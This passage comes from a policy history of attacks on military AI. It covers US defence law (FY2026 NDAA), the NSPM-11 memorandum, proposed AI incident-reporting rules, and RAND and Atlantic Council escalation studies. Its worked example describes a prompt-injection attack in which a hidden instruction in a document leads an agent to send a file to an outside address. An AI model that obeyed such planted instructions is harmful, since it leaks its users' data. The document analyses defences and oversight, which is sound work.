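The Chinese merchant ship mentioned at the start of this history shows how difficult the diagnosis is. Homeland Security Newswire reports, in a single sentence, that US forces nearly boarded the ship because of an AI-assisted assessment that it was taking nuclear components to Iran. With so little detail, the near-boarding is treated here as a claim, and the public explanation for the error is incomplete.

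Several causes are possible. The system could have confused two ships with similar names, relied on an old cargo record, or produced a link that appeared in none of its sources. Analysts could have mistaken a tentative answer for a firm one. Or someone could have planted a false report to embarrass the United States, provoke a quarrel with China, or draw attention away from another ship.

The wrong assessment by itself can't separate these explanations. In general,

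odds of deception afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the evidence if there was deception ÷ chance of the evidence if there was not)

If deception and honest error are equally likely to produce the output the analysts saw, the fraction is one and the odds don't change. Suppose investigators think deception lies behind one bad assessment in 20, which is odds of 1 to 19. They then find that the key document came from a website registered a month earlier, and judge this ten times as likely under deception as under honest error. The odds rise to 10 to 19, or about 34 percent. That would justify further investigation but would be a poor basis for accusing a foreign government.

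To trace an error to a document, investigators need a record of what the system read and when, and a copy of the exact version of the model. They could then run the question again without the suspect document and see whether the conclusion changes. If it does, they know that the document caused the error, but not whether its author meant to deceive. Without such records they may never learn the cause, and the same trick or fault could cause another error.

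### Two views of what attacks on military AI could lead to

A mistaken boarding could start a crisis between nuclear powers. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026) examines this kind of danger. RAND Europe wrote the study for the British Foreign Office and published it on 29 September. It uses five scenarios to illustrate how attacks on AI in armed forces and critical infrastructure might affect strategic stability, which broadly means how far rivals can avoid a war that neither wants. Scenarios can show that a chain of events is possible, but not how likely it is.

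RAND's first finding was that AI systems that seem vulnerable make British defence less credible to both enemies and allies. A state that falsely claimed it could blind Britain's drones might still benefit, and Britain would find the claim hard to disprove without revealing how it tests the drones.

It also found that such attacks may favour the side on the offensive. The war in Ukraine is a partial counterexample, because the tyres and stripes, if they work at all, protect whichever side is under fire from AI-guided weapons. The finding is more plausible when an aggressor blinds an opponent's warning systems just before an invasion.

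The findings on attribution have better support. RAND warns that states could mistake an ordinary malfunction for an attack, or blame the wrong attacker, which could lead to miscalculation and mistrust. The merchant ship is an example of how a malfunction and an attack can be confused. As attack tools become easier to get, non-state groups add to the difficulty of identifying the attacker. *Claudini* and *Agent Hacks Agents* showed in 2026 how much of the search for attacks an AI agent can do, although a group would still have to deliver the attack to a military system.

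RAND's last finding is that an attack meant to disrupt conventional operations could accidentally hit part of a nuclear system, because some of the command, control and communications systems that states use to direct their forces serve both conventional and nuclear forces. The victim might take this for preparation for a nuclear strike. SIPRI (2025), a Swedish peace research institute, had already argued that even without an attack, AI outside nuclear weapon systems can affect nuclear escalation by shortening the time for decisions or by giving leaders opaque recommendations that incline them to act. False data in such a system would make both problems worse.

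Kunertova takes a calmer view in her report for the Atlantic Council, which drew on interviews, an expert workshop and its own scenarios. In her view, military AI's vulnerabilities are the same in kind as existing cyber risks, but their consequences differ once forces depend on it. She considers people more vulnerable than the data, algorithms or computing power, because they fall for phishing and lose skills that they hand over to machines. She also argues that states will react to damage and casualties rather than to whether AI was involved. Workshop participants ranked possible responses to an imaginary mass attack by AI-enabled drones on the Baltic region. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, and regarded a nuclear burst meant to disable electronics as highly escalatory and politically unacceptable.

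The two studies disagree less than this suggests. Kunertova also expects states to have trouble telling foreign interference from system failure, because complex systems break down on their own. Her claim about vulnerabilities is right for many attack routes, such as stolen passwords, jammed links and bribed staff. It fits learned flaws less well, because ordinary patches don't remove them. But RAND's argument does not depend on the vulnerabilities being new, since an old form of deception could start a war if it reached a critical system at the wrong moment.

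Kunertova and RAND differ over how much to reveal. Kunertova recommends that NATO show that it is resilient but keep its sensitive AI systems opaque to adversaries, without weakening accountability inside the alliance. RAND wants governments to share information about incidents and new techniques with allies, review serious attacks afterwards, and set red lines and channels of communication with rivals. These recommendations are partly compatible, since governments can share test results with allies without showing them to enemies. Communicating with rivals is harder, because a government that asks an adversary whether it interfered with a system also reveals that the system failed.

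## 2025 to 2026: US law and orders on keeping defences current

The guidance from the NSA and its partners is voluntary, and DARPA's red team can't make anyone fix the flaws it finds in a vehicle. Congress went further in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, its annual defence policy act, which became law on 18 December 2025. Three sections require the Pentagon to secure its AI, write security into its contracts and assess the models it uses.

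### Three duties in the 2026 act

Section 1512 gave the defence secretary 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to bring in a department-wide policy on AI security. According to AGORA's online copy of the text, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the policy must cover prompt injection, jailbreaks, model extraction, tampering, data leaks, supply-chain attacks and malicious code hidden in model files. It must also set standards for testing and monitoring. Congress asked for a separate report by 31 August on current practice, the gaps in it, and commercial tools that protect AI systems while they run.

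The list of threats omits evasion, the attack that matters most for target recognition. The list is a minimum, so the Pentagon can add evasion, but a policy that covered only the listed threats could protect chatbots well and drones poorly. The section also sets no date for revising the policy.

Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to develop a framework of security standards covering insider threats, poisoned data, tampering, theft and incident reporting, and then to change its procurement rules so that companies that develop or host its AI have to follow them. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the strictest requirements should give protection similar to that of the government's national security systems. The law firm Crowell & Moring called the section an important first in *CMMC for AI?* (2026). But Congress set no deadline for the framework or the procurement rules,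 only for a progress update, which was due on 16 June. The defence secretary must also weigh the security benefits of each requirement against the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

Under section 1533, a team led by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer must write a standard method for assessing models, including test procedures and security requirements. The Pentagon must then use this method to assess every major AI system by 1 January 2028. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) defines a major system as one that is in operational use, has at least 500 users a year, and is important enough that a compromise would do serious harm.

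In *The NDAA*, a commentary for the legal research group LawAI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) object that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users. For example, a ship recogniser used by 40 analysts would fall below the user threshold. They also think the timetable is too slow for a field where new models come out many times a year. A supplier that releases a version every four months would release six between the act's passage and the deadline for the first assessments.

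Section 1532 of the act bars the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek and from companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea unless the secretary grants a waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Lawfare reports that the act also requires the intelligence agencies to track the safety and trustworthiness of their AI systems and adopt testing standards based on risk.

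### What happened to the deadlines

| Duty | Due | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Set up the assessment team (section 1533) | 1 June 2026 | Unclear |
| Issue an AI security policy (section 1512) | 16 June 2026 | No published policy apparent |
| Update Congress on contractor security (section 1513) | 16 June 2026 | Unclear |
| Report to Congress on AI security (section 1512) | 31 August 2026 | No published report apparent |
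| Finish the assessment method (section 1533) | 1 June 2027 | Not yet due |
| Assess all major systems (section 1533) | 1 January 2028 | Not yet due |

The Pentagon may have met all four of the 2026 deadlines. The act requires it to report to congressional committees, not to the public, so the lack of public reports is only weak evidence of delay. Basumallik and colleagues reviewed the act in July and did not report whether the Pentagon had met the June deadlines. They looked for a related committee on advanced AI, due by 1 April, and had found no public sign of it by the end of June. They did not count this against the Pentagon, which did not have to announce the committee.

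The Pentagon has probably made section 1513 harder to carry out. Congress wanted the new framework to extend existing schemes where feasible, including the Pentagon's scheme for certifying contractors' computer security. On 13 July the Pentagon suspended the next phase of that scheme, due to begin on 10 November, while it looked for ways to reduce the burden on contractors, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

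MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a binding instruction in force since 8 September. Programmers must treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must approve any change that AI makes to security-critical functions. Teams must also record which models, versions and significant data sets they used to write or test software. If a model turned out to have a backdoor, these records would show which programs to check. The instruction covers only software development, so it is much narrower than the policy Congress asked for in section 1512.

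The Pentagon has also shown that it can write AI requirements into contracts fairly quickly. In October it issued standard terms on "unbiased AI", which give a contractor 15 business days to answer a notice that a model's output may break the rules, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. The terms carry out a White House budget office memorandum dated a week before the 2026 act became law. A security clause could work similarly, with a notice of the flaw and a deadline for responding.

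### What Memorandum 11 changed

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. According to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), the memorandum aims to speed up AI adoption and improve protection against foreign theft and manipulation. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first.

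Memorandum 11 rescinded and replaced one that President Biden had issued in October 2024. Both direct agencies to adopt advanced commercial models and review their AI guidance every year, and both give the NSA's AI Security Center a role. The biggest loss is the 2024 memorandum's accompanying framework, which banned some uses of AI and set minimum safeguards for others that could do serious harm, including realistic testing before use and regular monitoring afterwards. Memorandum 11 also rescinded the earlier memorandum's associated guidance and ordered a new governance policy within 90 days, so agencies could have been without common rules for up to three months, although they could keep their own in the meantime.

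In 2024 the civilian AI Safety Institute was the main contact for companies that wanted the government to test their models. Memorandum 11 does not mention the institute or its successor, CAISI.

In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses the White House of paying lip service to civil liberties. Its criticism is more about how agencies use AI than how enemies attack it. The most important question for defence against attacks is whether the new governance policy restored the monitoring requirement.

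The parts of the memorandum that bear most directly on current defences are:

| Order | Responsible | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Update the directive on autonomous weapons, then review it every year | Defence secretary | 3 September |
| Issue a governance policy for AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office | 3 September |
| Plan computing facilities, including an AI test range | White House science adviser and budget office | 3 September |
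| Form security partnerships with AI companies | Defence and energy secretaries, director of national intelligence and NSA | 3 October |
| Set baseline AI security practices | Director of national intelligence, defence secretary and NSA | 3 October |
| Submit standard test methods | Defence secretary, through the NSA, and director of national intelligence | 3 October |

Yearly reviews are an improvement on section 1512, which requires none, but guidance would still become outdated between them. At the rate MITRE was adding techniques to its catalogue up to May 2026, it would add about 50 between one review and the next.

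The partnerships are meant to protect the most advanced models, including from distillation attacks. They may involve sharing threat intelligence, vetting staff and holding joint red-team exercises. These exercises could be valuable because the company can give testers white-box access and the NSA may know what foreign intelligence services are trying. But the exercises are optional, and the partnerships cover only "willing" companies.

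Standard test methods could make it easier to compare products, which Vassilev and colleagues at NIST found almost impossible in the research literature. But a fixed set of attacks would have the same weakness as AutoAttack. A standard would last longer if it specified testers' time, number of attempts and knowledge of the defence, but let them choose the attacks. The memorandum asks for methods that cover "sustainment" as well as initial approval, so retesting after deployment is at least within their scope.

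Another provision could delay security fixes. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This guards against a supplier inserting a backdoor or switching a system off. But a developer who discovers a new jailbreak might update its public model immediately and have to wait for permission to update the military one. Agencies could avoid the delay by approving urgent fixes in advance, provided they test them afterwards.

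The memorandum also defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting, analysing and recovering from failures, including adversarial attacks. The public text never uses the term again and does not assign responsibility for this work to anyone. A classified annex, due within 90 days, might assign it.

It is unclear which of the documents the agencies finished on time. The baseline practices and test methods go to White House officials for review before publication, so an agency could meet its deadline without releasing anything. Grok and ChatGPT were added to GenAI.mil on 31 August, a move Vincent called long-anticipated, and the US agencies published their advisory on Chinese distillation in September. Both events fell close to the deadlines and fit the memorandum's aims, but neither is known to have resulted from it.

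A separate accord between the White House and AI companies sets firmer dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month to monitor model safety. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These commitments apply to the companies' models in general, not the military versions.

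### The incident programme in the House bill

The House bill for fiscal 2027 would require the Pentagon to collect reports of AI failures and act on them. The details below come from the May text in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, and later versions may differ.

The Pentagon would have to require prompt reports of incidents and vulnerabilities. An incident is any event in which an AI system:

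- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm
- operates outside its approved limits
- seriously degrades a mission, in real use or a realistic test
- behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant harm

A vulnerability is an exploitable weakness that could affect a mission, compromise a system or cause unintended behaviour. A weakness counts as a vulnerability even if nobody has exploited it.

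This definition is practical because the person reporting does not need to know whether an enemy was involved. The near-boarding of the Chinese merchant ship would probably qualify as a near miss, whether the cause was planted data or an honest error. Investigators could determine the cause later, and the programme would have to give them timely access to logs, system data and information about the model. The definition would help less with attacks that leave no visible failure, such as a pattern that hides a vehicle.

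An official chosen by the defence secretary would receive the reports, look for recurring problems and sort each case into one of three levels:

| Level of response | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Local | The bill sets no further steps |
| Programme | The official coordinates any repairs, retests or limits on use that the secretary considers appropriate |
| Department-wide | The same, plus a written plan of correction and a check that the measures in it are in place before operational use continues |

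The sorting is therefore important. The official might class a flaw in one office's agent as local even though dozens of other offices have built agents on the same model. A good rule would be to classify a flaw by how widely the affected component is used rather than by where somebody first noticed it.

Service members, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors could report in good faith through a protected process. The Pentagon could not discipline them or penalise their contracts just for reporting. Without this protection, a contractor who found a flaw in its own product would have good reason to keep quiet. The process doesn't cover outside researchers, who have found many of the attacks in this history. Congress would get annual reports from 2027 to 2031, with a count of cases at each level and a summary of the trends.

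The House committee approved the bill by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The Senate failed to open debate on its own version on 14 July, when Democrats objected to the Iran war and the level of spending. The full House passed its bill on 22 July. Gungor and Guldogan (2026), in *US House passes defense authorization bill*, and Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA* give the vote as 216 to 212, but MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* gives 219 to 206. The MeriTalk article also confirms that the incident programme was still in the bill.

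The bill had not become law by early December. On 3 December, Senate majority leader John Thune took a procedural step that would let senators pass it together with a stopgap measure to fund the government. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, reported that a text could appear that weekend. Some lawmakers feared that Congress would fail to pass a defence act for the first time in decades, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026). If that happens, supporters of the incident programme will have to start again in the new Congress, which sits from 3 January. Negotiators could also drop the programme from any compromise that passes.

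*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a separate bill from senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, which would apply to developers with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. They would have to report serious incidents, such as the theft of a model's parameters, within 72 hours. They would have seven days to report a material vulnerability, counted from when they discovered that it was material, which leaves a company some room to delay that judgement.

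### From a published attack to a fix

Suppose university researchers publish a new way to hide instructions in documents, and it works on one of the models behind GenAI.mil. The table shows what would happen at each step under these laws, orders and bills. "In force" means a rule is binding now. "Ordered" means a law or the memorandum requires an agency to create something, which may not exist yet. "Proposed" means the step appears only in a bill.

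| Step | Who is responsible | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Warn companies about the attack | NSA's AI Security Center, through its partnerships | Ordered |
| Report that a military model is affected | The developer, within seven days | Proposed (Senate bill) |
| Report that an agent is affected | Staff and contractors, to the chosen official | Proposed (House bill) |
| Decide the level of response | The chosen official | Proposed (House bill) |
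| Find software written with the model | Software teams, from their records | In force |
| Find other systems that use the model | Chief digital and AI officer, from a registry of models | Proposed (House bill) |
| Repair the model | The developer, with government approval for material changes | Ordered |
| Retest it | Pentagon testers, with methods from the NSA and the assessment team | Ordered; the team's method is due in June 2027 |
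| Confirm the repair before use continues | The chosen official | Proposed (House bill) |

An Army captain reads the researchers' paper and tries the method on an agent her unit built. The agent sends a file to an address named in the document. She reports the incident, and the official calls for a department-wide response because thousands of other agents use the same model.

Retraining the model could take weeks, so the official first restricts what agents can do. Blocking them from sending files outside the department stops the captain's version of the attack on the first day. A hidden instruction could still make an agent leave something out of a summary, so users would need a warning until the developer had a better defence.

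The developer then trains the model on examples from the paper, and the published attack stops working. The May text requires the official to confirm that the planned measures are in place, but not that they work against a new attack. A tester who only replayed the researchers' documents would pass the model. MetaSecAlign had done well against known attacks before Nasr and colleagues wrote new ones for it. The retest should therefore include new attacks written by someone who knows how the repair works, and the official should keep the restriction on sending files until the retest is finished.

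If both bills failed, most of this process would disappear. The captain could still tell her superiors, and the developer would probably repair the model anyway because it has other customers. But no official would have the specific duty to link her report to the agents other people were using, or to stop people using those agents until somebody had checked the repair.

### The dispute over speed

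The House committee's bill also contains a framework for deploying new models quickly, which aims to make commercial models available on platforms such as GenAI.mil within 30 days of their public release. That would be a large change, since the Pentagon signed contracts with four leading AI companies in 2025, but Grok and ChatGPT did not reach GenAI.mil until the end of August 2026.

In a January 2026 memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Defence officials say that US forces need AI to make decisions faster than their opponents. There is also a security argument for adopting models quickly, because a newer model may resist attacks much better than the one it replaces. In PromptArmor's test, attacks succeeded nearly three times as often against Grok 4.5 as against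 Grok 4.7, so an office that spent a year approving Grok 4.5 would be using a model more vulnerable to attack.

If a supplier releases a version every 120 days and approval takes D days, the Pentagon has the latest version for a share of the time equal to

(120 − D) / 120

If D is 30 days, the Pentagon has the latest version 75 percent of the time. If D is 90 days, that falls to 25 percent, and at 120 days or more the Pentagon never has the latest version. Staff who find the approved tools out of date may also turn to unapproved ones. Congress told the Pentagon to examine this risk in the section 1512 report.

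The case for caution is strongest for the period after approval. Suppose researchers discover attacks on a model at a steady rate, and the model spends 30 days in review and then a year in use. Then 92 percent of the discoveries (365 ÷ 395) come after approval. Extending the review to 90 days only reduces this to 80 percent, so a longer review is a poor substitute for monitoring the model in use. However, people probably attack a new model hardest in its first weeks, which would make waiting somewhat more useful than it is under a steady rate.

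Gillibrand says the Pentagon is deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place". Her bill with Banks would require companies to confirm every 90 days that the information they gave the Pentagon about their models and security is still accurate. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* also calls for strong safeguards in the fiscal 2027 act. Basumallik and colleagues complain that safeguards arrive too slowly. Under Memorandum 11, agencies had until 3 October 2026 to speed up their purchase of new models, but the standard method for assessing those models isn't due until eight months later.

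The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. The 30-day framework includes adversarial testing, supply-chain checks, continuous monitoring and a registry of each model's versions and security status. Another section of the May text would require policies for weapons and targeting software that provide for both rapid fielding after a model changes and periodic re-evaluation. Fast deployment and close monitoring can support each other if the Pentagon can withdraw a model as quickly as it deployed it.

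They conflict if the testers haven't finished by day 30. Legally, testing should take priority, because 30 days is only an objective and the framework must comply with existing testing rules. But the incentives favour speed, because the chief digital and AI officer would have to measure how long it takes to evaluate, authorise, deploy and update a model, and report to Congress each year on progress towards the 30-day goal. The framework doesn't require anyone to measure how many attacks the tests catch or how long a known flaw stays in service. Adding the second figure to the annual report would let Congress see whether the Pentagon was repairing models as fast as it was deploying them.
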